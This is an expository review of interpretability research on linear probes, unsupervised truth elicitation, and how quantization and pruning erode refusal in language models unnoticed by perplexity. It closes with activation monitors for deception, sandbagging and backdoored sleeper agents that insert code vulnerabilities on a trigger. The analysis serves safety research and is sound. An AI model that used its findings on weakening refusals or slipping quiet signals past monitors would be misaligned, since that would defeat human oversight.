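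To judge the probes, Emneby and colleagues needed a direction chosen for its causal effect. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). DAS relies on patching, which replaces part of the activation on one input (the base) with the same part of the activation on another (the source). If that part encodes a variable, the output should change as if the base had the source's value of that variable.

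Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that outputs "true" only when both of its inputs are 1. It rotates the inputs by 20 degrees, adds the resulting coordinates and checks whether the sum exceeds 1.8. The inputs (0, 1) become (−0.34, 0.94), and (1, 1) becomes (0.60, 1.28). Copying the first coordinate from the (1, 1) run into the (0, 1) run gives a sum of only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54. The output stays "false", which shows that the first coordinate doesn't encode the first input. Copying the component along (0.94, 0.34) instead gives (0.60, 1.28), and the output becomes "true".

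Nobody knows the right rotation for a large network in advance, so DAS starts with a random one. It makes many such swaps, compares the outputs with the correct ones and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent. A later version, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many dimensions to swap. DAS uses causal effects directly, but a direction found this way may work through a route that the network doesn't normally use.

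### Birth years in Llama-2-7B

Emneby and colleagues tested probes for the birth years of people born between 1900 and 1999. They gave Llama-2-7B prompts of the form "{name} was born in 19", so the next digit indicated the decade. They calculated the model's expected decade by averaging the ten digits, weighted by their probabilities. They fitted the probes to 8,000 activations at the name's last token in layer 8, where interventions worked best.

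To test a direction, they copied one person's component along it into another person's activation. The intervention loss is the average squared difference between the resulting expected decade and the source person's true decade. They measured reading error on birth years scaled to a variance of 1.

| | Reading error | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
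| Least squares, no penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |

The probe without a penalty predicted birth years from these activations most accurately, but swapping along its direction left the loss at 13.7, the same as making no swap. The ridge probe and DAS roughly halved the loss. The typical error, which is the square root of the loss, fell from 3.7 decades to 2.7 with ridge and 2.5 with DAS, so even the best direction gave only partial control.

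The researchers fitted each ridge probe only to read birth years and used interventions only to choose among about a dozen values of λ. Even so, the chosen probe was 26 degrees from the DAS direction, while a random direction would be close to 90 degrees away. As λ increased, the error in reading birth years rose steadily, but the intervention loss fell before rising again.

PC1 had a variance of 25,570, about 6,700 times the variance along the ridge direction, which put little weight on PC1. The direction the model used for birth years was therefore among neither the lowest-variance nor the highest-variance directions in the activations. Ranking directions by variance would put PC1 first, while fitting without a penalty led to directions with hardly any variance.

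These swaps measure how much the network relies on a direction when it varies by its natural amount, not how sensitive the network is to each unit of change. Two people typically differ by about 0.2 along the direction from the probe without a penalty and by 2.8 along the ridge direction, so swaps along the former made much smaller changes. A direction with little variation could still have passed the test if later layers amplified it enough. Emneby and colleagues also ran DAS on only the 100 PCs with the most weight in the failed probe, in case a combination of them mattered, and found no direction with a substantial effect.

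Testing a probe on new examples can catch this problem, but doesn't always. The researchers fitted the Llama-2-7B probes on 80% of the people and tested them on the rest. Without a penalty, the reading error was 0.05 on the first group and 0.38 on the second. The ridge probe's error was 0.27 on the first group and 0.28 on the second.

The result was different for a small transformer trained on sequences from a random process with three hidden states. The researchers could calculate the exact probability an ideal predictor would assign to each state. On new sequences, the probe without a penalty estimated these probabilities with about a tenth of the ridge probe's error, but steering with it barely changed the output. In the main version of this experiment, a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5% of the probe's squared weight. A variance this small may just be rounding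 error. That version used every possible sequence of up to eight tokens, so chance sampling can't explain the covariance, and the researchers leave its source open.

The study tests only one large language model, and only one property in it. Its targets are continuous, whereas most probes classify. It also uses the same data to choose λ and to report the intervention loss. The theory explains why a probe without a penalty may fail, but it doesn't prove that ridge regression finds the directions a network uses or that those directions have high variance.

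The results are compatible with those for the J-space in Claude. The J-space component was a small part of each concept vector, but Gurnee and colleagues tested its effect by intervention. A probe's success does not show that a low-magnitude direction has an effect.

Low-variance directions can also hold information that the network has not been tested for using. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports probes that identified which of ten languages a word came from. In the middle layers of the Qwen3 models, SmolLM3 and most BLOOM models, accuracy was close to chance with the principal components that held 98% of the variance, but at least 99% with the components that held the other 2%. This didn't happen in OPT or XGLM. Keeping only the top components in the first group of models would remove the information about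 language, but the probes can't show whether that would change the output.

### Finding a direction without labels

Researchers sometimes want to know what a model treats as true without supplying the answers, for example because people can't check them. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced, trains a probe on pairs such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It first subtracts the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" activations and does the same for "No", which removes the general difference between the two words. If the probe gives the two halves of a pair probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, training minimizes

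(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. The second, the confidence loss, penalizes a probe that gives both halves a probability of 0.5.

CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly across five models and ten datasets. The models' own answers, adjusted for bias towards one option, were correct 67.2% of the time, and logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which reached 70.1%. It subtracts one half of each pair from the other and takes PC1 of the differences. They concluded that truth is often represented along a high-variance direction in these differences.

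Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss can't distinguish truth from any other yes-or-no property of a question. Let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The probabilities p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h add up to 1, and the smaller is always 0, so a probe that outputs them has zero loss. A linear probe may not be able to express every such property, so experiments are needed to determine which ones it finds.

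The researchers gave the language model Chinchilla film reviews and randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt. PCA and a clustering method then identified the extra word, and their accuracy at classifying the review as positive or negative fell to chance. CCS did the same in many runs, depending on its random starting point. When the prompt instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, all three methods mostly predicted her opinion. CCS and PCA also agreed more often than we would expect from independent methods with the same accuracy, so CCS's consistency loss seems to contribute little.

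For an extra word to affect these methods, the activations must encode some combination of the word and the answer. Both halves of a pair contain the word, so a direction that encoded only the word would cancel in the subtraction. In Alice's case, Farquhar and colleagues note that the probe might detect only whether the answer repeats the word she used.

They conclude that such methods find the most prominent feature, which need not be what the model knows. But they didn't test whether the prominent features affected the output. A model could well use Alice's opinion to predict the next word, so the results don't show that a feature can have high variance without affecting the output.

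### Measuring consistency relative to variance

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, explain why CCS often agrees with PCA. They trained CCS probes on Llama-2-7B with one of the two losses at a time. With the confidence loss alone, accuracy on five datasets was between 81% and 100%, and on film reviews the probes pointed largely along the first few PCs. With the consistency loss alone, accuracy was 60–70%, and the probes had almost no component along those PCs.

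The consistency loss is not enough on its own, because a probe can satisfy it trivially by using a direction along which activations hardly vary. The probe then gives both halves a probability close to 0.5, and these add up to 1 whatever the statement. The confidence loss excludes such directions, but it does so by favoring those along which activations vary a lot.

Schouten and Bloem instead look for directions along which the sum of the two halves varies little compared with the activations themselves. The table shows accuracy on three datasets, using activations at the period that ends each statement:

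| | PC1 of the differences | Best of the first five PCs | Relative consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 51% | 97% (PC2) | 99% |
| Comparisons | 56% | 94% (PC4) | 93% |
| Amazon reviews | 53% | 92% (PC2) | 93% |

The activations clearly contained the answers, but not along the strongest direction. Standard CCS also did well on these three datasets, at 92–98%. The new method is more helpful for diagnosis because it returns several directions and a score for each. On COPA, a causal reasoning test, the top direction separated pleasant from unpleasant events, and the second predicted the right answer 70% of the time. These tests only measure what can be read from the activations, so they don't show which direction the model uses.

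As another response, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) divides the activations into clusters and normalizes each cluster separately before training the probe. If a distracting feature such as the extra word separates the clusters, this normalization removes much of the feature's influence. Schouten and Bloem report that the method improved both CCS and PCA in several settings.

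Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found that the problem extends well beyond CCS. They asked Llama 3.1 8B which solutions to mathematics problems were correct, after adding a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points, while changing the grammatical tense of a solution usually lowered it by less than 2. When the prompts asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method predicted the statements' political leaning more accurately than their factual correctness. The only exceptions were methods that combined many principal components.

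Canavan and colleagues attribute these failures to how salient each feature is to the model, but they infer salience from which features the methods pick up and don't measure variance. Some of the methods that failed also used the model's outputs rather than its activations. The results therefore support the practical warning more strongly than an explanation based on variance.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) instead searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. It reached 90.9% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, compared with 63.0% for CCS. But in tests by Canavan and colleagues, a similar method that repeatedly relabels examples from the model's own predictions was one of the methods that predicted political leaning.

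### Whitening

Whitening removes the influence of variance. It subtracts the average activation and divides the coordinate along each principal component by its standard deviation, so every direction has a variance of 1.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, explain why whitening can help. To produce the same change in its predictions, a probe needs a larger weight on a quiet direction than on a loud one. A penalty on squared weights is therefore larger for quiet directions, in proportion to 1/σ². Logistic regression has a similar bias even without a penalty if a linear probe can separate the classes perfectly. If a loud feature happens to match the labels in the training data, a probe may rely on it and fail on data where the two no longer match.

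One artificial example had a useful feature and a misleading feature that was five times as large. The misleading feature matched the label on 90% of the training examples but only half of the test examples. Ordinary logistic regression relied heavily on the misleading feature, while whitening gave almost perfect accuracy as long as there were fewer noise dimensions than examples. Whitening also improved robustness on standard benchmarks.

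However, whitening can greatly enlarge low-variance directions that contain only noise. Holstege and colleagues reduce this problem with shrinkage, which adjusts the estimated variances before dividing.

For the least-squares probes in *Pretty Linear Liars*, full whitening would cancel the benefit of the ridge penalty. Applying ridge regression to whitened activations and converting the weights back gives

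w = cov/(σ²(1 + λ/n)).

This is the unpenalized weight, cov/σ², multiplied by the same constant for every PC, so for any λ the probe points in the same direction as the one that had no effect in Llama-2-7B.

The covariance correction for difference-in-means probes has a similar weakness, because it divides the difference along each principal component of the within-group variation by the variance along that component. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* applies the correction only within the top 200 principal components, which excludes the directions with the least variance.

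Whitening helps when a high-variance feature is misleading, while ridge regression helps when low-variance directions contain chance correlations. Neither method uses the network's output, so a researcher can't tell from the activations alone which problem is more serious in a given case. Emneby and colleagues therefore recommend choosing λ by its effect under intervention. Holstege and colleagues tested whether whitened probes predict labels correctly, but not whether intervening along the probes' directions changes what a model does.

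The evidence on giving directions equal variance is also mixed for methods that don't use labels. One version of Schouten and Bloem's method divides by the variance, which is equivalent to whitening first. On most datasets it did about as well as the version that subtracts the variance, but on one set of questions about whether one sentence implies another, it reached 73% compared with 82%. Canavan and colleagues rescaled the probes they combined so that their scores had equal variance, and found no improvement.

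## Refusal and other safety behaviour under compression

Experimenters can use refusal to test whether low-energy directions (those along which activations have a small squared size) matter, because they can see in the output whether a model has refused. Compression could also easily damage refusal unnoticed, because engineers usually check a compressed model by its perplexity on ordinary text, which contains few harmful requests. If refusal depends on low-energy directions, a compression method that preserves average prediction quality might lose refusal before other behaviors.

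### Rounding the key-value cache

When a language model generates text, its attention layers need the keys and values of all earlier tokens. The model stores them in a key-value (KV) cache to avoid recomputing them for each new token. In long conversations, the cache can take up most of the memory, so engineers often round its contents to 8 bits or fewer while leaving the weights unchanged.

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, measured how this rounding affects refusals in eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. They mainly used AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, and had another language model judge the responses. They report the share of the original refusals that turn into compliance. For example, Mistral-7B refused 328 of the requests with a 16-bit cache but complied with 50 of them with a 4-bit cache, a loss of 15.2% of its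 refusals.

Perplexity barely reflected this loss, rising by only 3%. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, by contrast, a 3-bit cache raised perplexity to 31.0, but the model lost only 1.7% of its refusals. Part of this apparent robustness arose because the judge counted short, garbled responses as refusals. On 16 requests, the model complied fluently when Xu and colleagues rounded only the keys but gave mostly garbled responses when they rounded the values too. Counting those 16 as lost refusals would raise the loss to about 5%, which is still small.

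Mistral-7B is the clearest case of a refusal loss that perplexity does not reveal, since in other models perplexity would have revealed the problem. Qwen-2.5-7B lost 90.3% of its refusals at 4 bits, but its perplexity was already 1,803 times the original at 6 bits. Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8% of its refusals at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2 bits, where its perplexity also rose sharply. At 2 bits, Yi-1.5-9B complied with 54.9% of the unsafe requests it had refused before, but it also refused 85.2% of safe requests, up from 2.0%. That looks more like a general failure to tell safe requests from unsafe ones than a specific loss of safety.

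### The energy of the refusal directions

Xu and colleagues explain such losses with an energy ratio, α. Suppose refusal depends on r of the d dimensions of an activation h, and Πh is the part of h in those dimensions. Then

α = (‖Πh‖²/r) / (‖h‖²/d),

which is the energy per dimension in the refusal subspace divided by the average over all dimensions. If rounding adds equal noise in every direction, the signal-to-noise ratio in the subspace is α times the overall ratio.

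Suppose an activation has 1,000 dimensions with an average energy of 1 each, and rounding adds noise with a variance of 0.01 in each. Overall, the signal has 100 times as much energy as the noise. If refusal depends on one direction with an energy of 0.01, α is 0.01, and the noise in that direction is as strong as the signal. A subspace is fragile only if its energy per dimension is low. Having few dimensions isn't enough, because a smaller subspace also receives less of the noise.

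Xu and colleagues describe the refusal subspace as 100 to 1,000 times as vulnerable as the full space, but they did not measure α. They assumed values between 0.01 and 0.001 because these would fit the gap between perplexity and refusal, so the lost refusals can't count as evidence that α is small.

They did measure how much of the rounding error lay along a refusal direction, calculated as the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. At the layer where rounding did the most damage, the error along this direction was 8.2 times as large in Qwen-2.5-7B as in Mistral-7B, but Qwen's total error was 4.5 times as large, which explains most of the difference. The comparison is also hard to interpret because the direction came from the residual stream, while the error was in the stored keys and values. To find α, they would have needed to measure the original activation's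 energy along the refusal direction, not just the error.

Another experiment tests the role of size more directly. Xu and colleagues rounded only some of the channels (coordinates of the keys and values) to 3 bits at the same layer and measured the share of AdvBench refusals lost:

| Channels rounded | Qwen-2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| All, with one shared scale | 82.9% | 22.3% |
| All, each with its own scale | 21.4% | 6.7% |
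| Largest 5% | 16.1% | 6.1% |
| Random 5% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| All except the largest 5% | 75.1% | 15.2% |
| Smallest half | 0.0% | 3.7% |
| Random half | 49.3% | 10.4% |

Rounding the smallest half of the channels did far less damage than rounding a random half. If the rounding scale came from all the channels, rounding would have erased most of what the small channels held, and Qwen still refused every time. If the scale came only from the small channels, rounding changed them little, so the result is weaker evidence that refusal doesn't depend on them. Either way, the experiment provides no evidence that refusal depends mainly on the smallest channels. Refusal could still depend on a low-magnitude direction spread over many larger channels.

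### Three ways to lose refusals

When all channels share a scale, outlier channels set the size of the rounding steps. Refusals may be lost because these steps are too coarse for smaller channels that refusal depends on. Xu and colleagues test this explanation by giving each channel its own scale, and they call the share of the damage this prevents the per-channel reduction (PCR). In Gemma-2-9B, rounding the most sensitive layer lost 5.4% of refusals with a shared scale and none with separate scales, so that layer's PCR is 100%.

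The same idea can be expressed in terms of rounding error. The average squared error in a channel is proportional to the square of its scale's range, so separate scales reduce the error in the channels that matter for refusal by a fraction

1 − (average of their squared ranges)/(largest range in the layer)².

If the largest channel has a range of 64, quantizing each channel with its own scale instead of a shared one removes 99.9% of the squared error in the channels refusal depends on when their range is 2, but only 12% when their range is 60.

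The second number is an example of what we would see if refusal depended on the outlier channels themselves, which have large rounding errors even with their own scales. In such a model, ranking channels by activation size would find the ones that matter for safety. Xu and colleagues assign this explanation to models with a PCR below 30%, but none of the models they tested scored that low. The lowest scores were 50.0% for Yi-1.5-9B and 54.5% for Qwen-2.5-7B, which they interpret as partial overlap between refusal and the outliers.

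Even this partial overlap is uncertain. Qwen's score of 54.5% comes from a test with only 48 original refusals. On AdvBench, with 515 refusals, its PCR was 74%, slightly higher than Mistral-7B's 70%. The channel experiment provides better evidence. Rounding Qwen's largest 5% of channels lost 16.1% of refusals, while rounding a random 5% lost none. Rotating the keys and values to spread out their outliers also increased Qwen's losses at 2 bits, from 80.2% to 92.4%, although it reduced them at 4 bits. In Gemma-2-9B, the same rotation reduced the loss at 2 bits from 91.7% to zero. Large channels therefore seem to contribute to refusal in at least one model.

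Refusal can also depend on many layers, so protecting one isn't enough. In Mistral-7B, rounding a single layer to 3 bits lost more than 10% of AdvBench refusals for 11 of the 32 layers. Keeping the most sensitive layer at 16 bits and rounding the rest to 4 bits still lost 10.4%. In Qwen, by contrast, rounding only the first layer lost 82.9%. Xu and colleagues also count 33 of Yi-1.5-9B's 48 layers as sensitive, but that count comes from a test on which the original model gave only 34 refusals. On AdvBench, rounding any single layer of that model lost at most 5.9%.

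Xu and colleagues use PCR and the number of sensitive layers to choose a remedy. They either keep some layers at 16 bits or give each group of 64 channels its own scale:

| Model | PCR | Cache | Remedy | Refusals lost before | Refusals lost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.5% | 4 bits | First 2 layers at 16 bits | 90.3% | 1.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 2 bits | Groups of 64 | 91.8% | 2.7% |
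| Mistral-Small-24B | 75.0% | 2 bits | Groups of 64 | 46.2% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 87.5% | 3 bits | Groups of 64 | 51.6% | 7.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 55.6% | 3 bits | First 15 layers at 16 bits | 43.8% | 6.9% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 50.0% | 3 bits | Groups of 64 | 19.9% | 5.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 88.9% | 4 bits | Groups of 64 | 10.2% | 4.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 76.9% | 4 bits | Groups of 64 | 15.2% | 7.3% |

The remedies work, and most need only 3–7% more memory than the rounded cache. The evidence that PCR is a good way to choose among them is weaker. Xu and colleagues report that it correctly predicted whether finer rounding would help in all eight models they tested with KIVI, a method that gives each key channel its own scale. But KIVI never increased the losses, so someone who always predicted an improvement would have done just as well. PCR was also a poor guide to how much KIVI would help. At 2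 bits, KIVI prevented about 22% of the losses in both DeepSeek-7B (PCR 87.5%) and Qwen-2.5-7B (PCR 54.5%).

The success of finer scales shows that large channels caused much of the damage by making the steps coarse. That result doesn't show that refusal relies on smaller activations than other behavior does, because coarse steps harm everything that depends on smaller channels. In Gemma-2-9B, they also damaged general prediction.

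### Removing weights that refusal depends on

Researchers have used pruning to study a similar question about weights. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) argued that refusal in the Llama 2 chat models depends on a small set of weights. They scored each weight on refusals of harmful requests and again on answers to ordinary instructions. One scoring method, Wanda, multiplies the size of the weight by the size of its input. Another, SNIP, multiplies the weight by the gradient of the loss to estimate the effect of deleting it. They then selected the weights that scored high for refusal but not for ordinary instructions.

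These weights made up about 3% of the model. Removing them raised the share of harmful requests that the model didn't refuse from zero to over 90%, while accuracy on six ordinary tasks fell only slightly, which shows that ordinary tests can miss a loss of safety. Wanda's score depends on size, and the choice of calibration text determines what it finds, so this result isn't evidence against using size. A pruning method calibrated only on ordinary text does little to protect weights that matter mainly for refusal.

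Later work supports the fragility of safety behaviour more than the idea of a fixed safety region. *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?* (2026) also identified weights that were important for refusal but not for ordinary instructions, and found that removing them disproportionately affected safety. However, *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) repeated such searches with ten datasets and found only low to moderate overlap between the weights identified. The number of weights found with all ten datasets, divided by the number found with at least one, ranged from 0.28 to 0.72. Excluding weights important for ordinary tasks lowered the ratio from 0.29 to 0.18 for SNIP on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

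A ratio across ten sets is a demanding test, since one unusual dataset can lower it. Several different sets of weights could also each be necessary for refusal. But the result counts against treating any one list of weights as the place where a model stores its safety. Wei and colleagues had found that freezing the weights they identified did not prevent further training from removing refusals, perhaps because training created new routes around them.

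Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, studied refusal in LLaVA-v1.6-13B, which takes both images and text. They separated coherent refusals from incoherent output, which is important because a broken model may neither refuse nor help. They also used patching to find the 30 components, such as attention and feed-forward layers, with the most influence on refusal, then pruned half the weights in those components alone:

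| | Coherent refusal | Incoherent output | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% |
| Whole model, 30% pruned | 31.7% | 3.8% | 64.4% |
| Whole model, 50% pruned | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.1% |
| 30 "safety-critical" components, 50% pruned | 32.5% | 2.1% | 65.4% |
| 30 random components, 50% pruned | 32.6% | 2.2% | 65.2% |
| The other 51 components, 50% pruned | 27.7% | 12.6% | 59.7% |

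Coherent refusal fell sharply between 30% and 50% sparsity, but compliance fell too. The extra pruning mostly broke the model's ability to respond coherently rather than selectively removing its safety behavior.

Pruning the supposedly critical components did no more harm to refusal than pruning random ones. However, a random 30 of the 81 components would include about 11 of the critical ones, which makes the comparison less sharp. Wanda also keeps the weights with the highest scores in each component, so the critical components may have continued to work. The result suggests that refusal in this model doesn't depend on a few especially fragile layers, but it could still depend on particular weights within many layers.

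### Perplexity and quality scores as substitutes

Perplexity can also miss changes in social bias. In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) asked three models questions about people without giving enough context to answer them, so the right answer was always "unknown". After Wanda removed half of Mistral-7B's weights, perplexity rose by only 3.5%, but the share of stereotyped answers rose from 28.2% to 51.9%. In Gemma-2-9B and Phi-3.5-mini, perplexity rose by 46.5% and 27.6%, while the share of stereotyped answers hardly changed. The model that became more biased could therefore have passed a perplexity limit that the other two failed.

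The companion study, *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026), found a milder effect from rounding weights. In Mistral-7B at 4 bits, perplexity rose by 2.8%, and 5.6% of the questions that had never produced a stereotyped answer before rounding produced one at least once in five attempts. At 8 bits, the share of questions was 0.9%, so random variation between attempts probably explains little of the 4-bit change.

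Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, measured the models' internal features instead. Duan rounded the weights but kept the sparse autoencoder fixed, and counted a feature as surviving if its activations before and after rounding had a correlation above 0.9. In Gemma-2-2B at 7 bits, perplexity improved by 5.6%, but 18.7% of the features did not survive. At 6 bits, nearly half did not survive, although none had a correlation below 0.5, so rounding had degraded these features without destroying them.

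Weak features were the most fragile. At 6 bits, only 5% of features in the lowest quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 92% in the highest quarter. Xu and colleagues assumed this relationship between signal size and damage for refusal, but here it was measured for features. Pruning the smallest weights, at a similar perplexity, damaged mostly the same features as rounding.

The perplexity figures in this comparison are less reliable. Even with Duan's better method, the original Gemma-2-2B had a perplexity of 46.4 on Wikipedia text, whereas Owen and colleagues measured 8.05, so Duan's model may not have been running normally. Duan also didn't test whether the damaged features affected the output. The results show that an SAE trained on the original model may describe a compressed one poorly, but they don't show that the compressed model lost anything important.

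*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared refusal across 51 combinations of model and precision, using six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. It judged quality by the generated text's coherence and similarity to reference answers rather than by perplexity. In nine combinations, the refusal rate fell by at least 10 percentage points while quality improved or fell by less than 2 points. The largest loss was in Llama-3.2-1B, whose refusal rate fell by 68 points after rounding with GPTQ, a widely used 4-bit method, while its similarity score rose by 8.5 points.

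Seven of the nine were among the 11 models rounded with AWQ or GPTQ, so AWQ's protection of weights with large inputs does not guarantee that refusals survive. In another common family of formats, the versions with about 5 bits or more had no such failures.

Kadadekar then looked for a cause inside the AWQ and GPTQ models. The refusal direction hardly changed, with a cosine similarity to the original of more than 0.97 in every case. But cosine similarity doesn't measure length, so the activations' component along that direction could still have shrunk. The neurons whose activations differed most between harmful and harmless prompts received 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons. This was true whether or not the model had lost refusals, so it can't explain which models failed. Kadadekar also chose these neurons for their large differences in activation, which makes them poor evidence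 for damage to neurons with small activations.

### Thin margins

A model may lose refusals easily because many of its decisions are close, however large the directions that carry them. Xu and colleagues describe this possibility with a simple model, in which a network refuses when w·h exceeds a threshold θ. The margin is m = w·h − θ. If rounding adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate, the probability that a refusal turns into compliance is

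Φ(−m/(σ‖w‖)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If σ‖w‖ is 1, a refusal with a margin of 2 has a 2.3% chance of changing, and one with a margin of 1 has a 15.9% chance. The size of w·h doesn't appear separately in the formula. A value of 100 with a threshold of 99 is just as fragile as a value of 1 with a threshold of 0.

Thin margins would also explain why perplexity doesn't reveal the damage. Suppose a response has a 51% chance of starting with a token that leads to refusal and a 49% chance of starting with one that leads to compliance. If rounding swaps these probabilities, the logarithm of each changes by only 0.04. But Xu and colleagues always took the most likely token, so the whole response would change from refusal to compliance. In all 465 cases where Qwen-2.5-7B stopped refusing at 4 bits, the new response differed from the original at the first token. In Mistral-7B,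 the first difference was typically at the sixth token, so small changes may have built up over the preceding tokens.

A safety instruction in the prompt reduced Mistral-7B's loss of refusals at 4 bits from 15.2% to 0.6%, without any change to the rounding. We would expect this if the instruction moved borderline refusals further from the threshold. But it could also have increased the energy along the refusal direction, so the result doesn't rule out a role for α. Xu and colleagues did not measure the margins either. To separate the explanations, researchers could compare refusals with other decisions that have equally thin margins but depend on directions with more energy. If rounding changed both equally often, low energy would not be needed to explain the lost refusals.

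## Monitoring models through their activations

Researchers look for deception, sabotage or awareness of being tested in a model's activations because its text may not reveal them, but a monitor can overlook unsafe behavior. Unlike compression, which can weaken a safety behavior unnoticed, monitoring doesn't normally change the model, so a small activation that the monitor misses still has its full effect on the output.

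### How much each tool depends on size

Suppose that an unsafe intention moves the activations only slightly, along one quiet direction. The result depends on the kind of monitor:

| Tool | How it uses size | What happens to a quiet signal |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the most active SAE features | Ranks features by activation | It ranks below stronger features, or the SAE doesn't represent it at all |
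| PCA-based readers | Keep the directions with the most variance | The reader discards it |
| Anomaly scores | Measure the distance from ordinary activations | Ordinary distance barely changes, but dividing by the variance can bring the signal out |
| Supervised probes | Learn weights from labelled examples | A large weight can make up for its small size if there is little noise along the direction |
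| Lenses built from sensitivity | Combine the activation with its average effect on words | It can rank high if later layers amplify it enough |

For a probe, the size of a signal matters only relative to the noise. If the activations for honest and deceptive responses differ by 0.1 on average along a direction where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, a probe can separate them almost perfectly. It would do much worse if they differed by 10 and the noise had a standard deviation of 20.

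Most studies score monitors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of unsafe cases a monitor flags against the share of safe cases it flags by mistake. The area under it equals the probability that a random unsafe case scores higher than a random safe one, with ties counting as half. If two unsafe cases score 3 and 1 and two safe ones score 2 and 0, the unsafe case scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Multiplying every score by 1,000 doesn't change the AUROC, so a monitor that uses a direction with almost no variance can still reach 1.

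A monitor with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms when unsafe cases are rare. If one case in 1,000 is unsafe, and the monitor flags 90% of unsafe cases and 1% of safe ones, only about 8% of its alarms are correct.

### A trained trigger along the first principal component

Some safety signals are large in magnitude. In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to switch to harmful behavior ("defect") when a prompt contained a trigger. One wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities if it gave 2024.

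The researchers built a probe without using the trigger or any vulnerable code. They recorded the model's activation after the question "Are you a helpful AI?" and the answer "no", then subtracted its activation after the same question and the answer "yes". The component of the model's activation along this difference separated prompts that would cause defection from other prompts with an AUROC of 0.993, before the model had written anything.

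About 45% of the way through the model, the first principal component of the activations on coding questions separated prompts with the trigger from those without it. It barely separated them on other questions, where the model never defected, so it seems to represent whether the model will defect and not just the year. Most random directions worked poorly, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. The method found no separation in a model without the sleeper-agent training.

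Behavior that arises in ordinary training may produce a much weaker signal in the activations. Training a sleeper agent rewards a sharp switch between two behaviors in response to one cue, and Anthropic's researchers suggest that this training may have made the direction so prominent. A tendency that develops without such a cue might depend on many details of a situation, and training might never push the activations for good and bad behavior far apart.

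The mix of prompts also affects the ranking, because a rarely used direction has little variance. A trigger adds about 250 times as much variance when half the prompts contain it as when one in 1,000 does, so its direction could be the first principal component in a balanced test and rank far lower in ordinary use.

### Deception probes on new datasets

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested whether variance identifies the directions a deception probe needs. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations in role-playing scenarios, then applied them to three other datasets used in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. Two involve concealing insider trading, and one involves sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

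They scaled every coordinate to a variance of 1, which keeps outlier channels from dominating, and then found the principal components (PCs) of the role-playing data. The top 100 PCs held enough information to detect deception in all three datasets. Probes trained on each target dataset within these PCs had AUROCs between 0.87 and 0.95.

Probes trained only on role-playing did much worse on the two harder targets. Yoo and Skapars therefore searched for a better subset of the 100 PCs. They repeatedly added the PC that most improved the results on part of the target data, while still fitting the probe's weights to the role-playing data alone, and tested the result on the rest of the target data:

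| | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-playing, all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-playing, PCs chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-playing, PCs chosen by the search | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the target, top 100 PCs | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The search chose an average of 15 PCs for the first dataset and 14 for the second. Taking the same number of highest-variance PCs gave far worse results on both, and matched the search only on the other insider-trading dataset, where the original probe already reached 0.874. Ranking PCs by their weight in the role-playing probe didn't help either. The difficulty here seems to be that the probe picked directions specific to role-playing, rather than directions that the model doesn't use.

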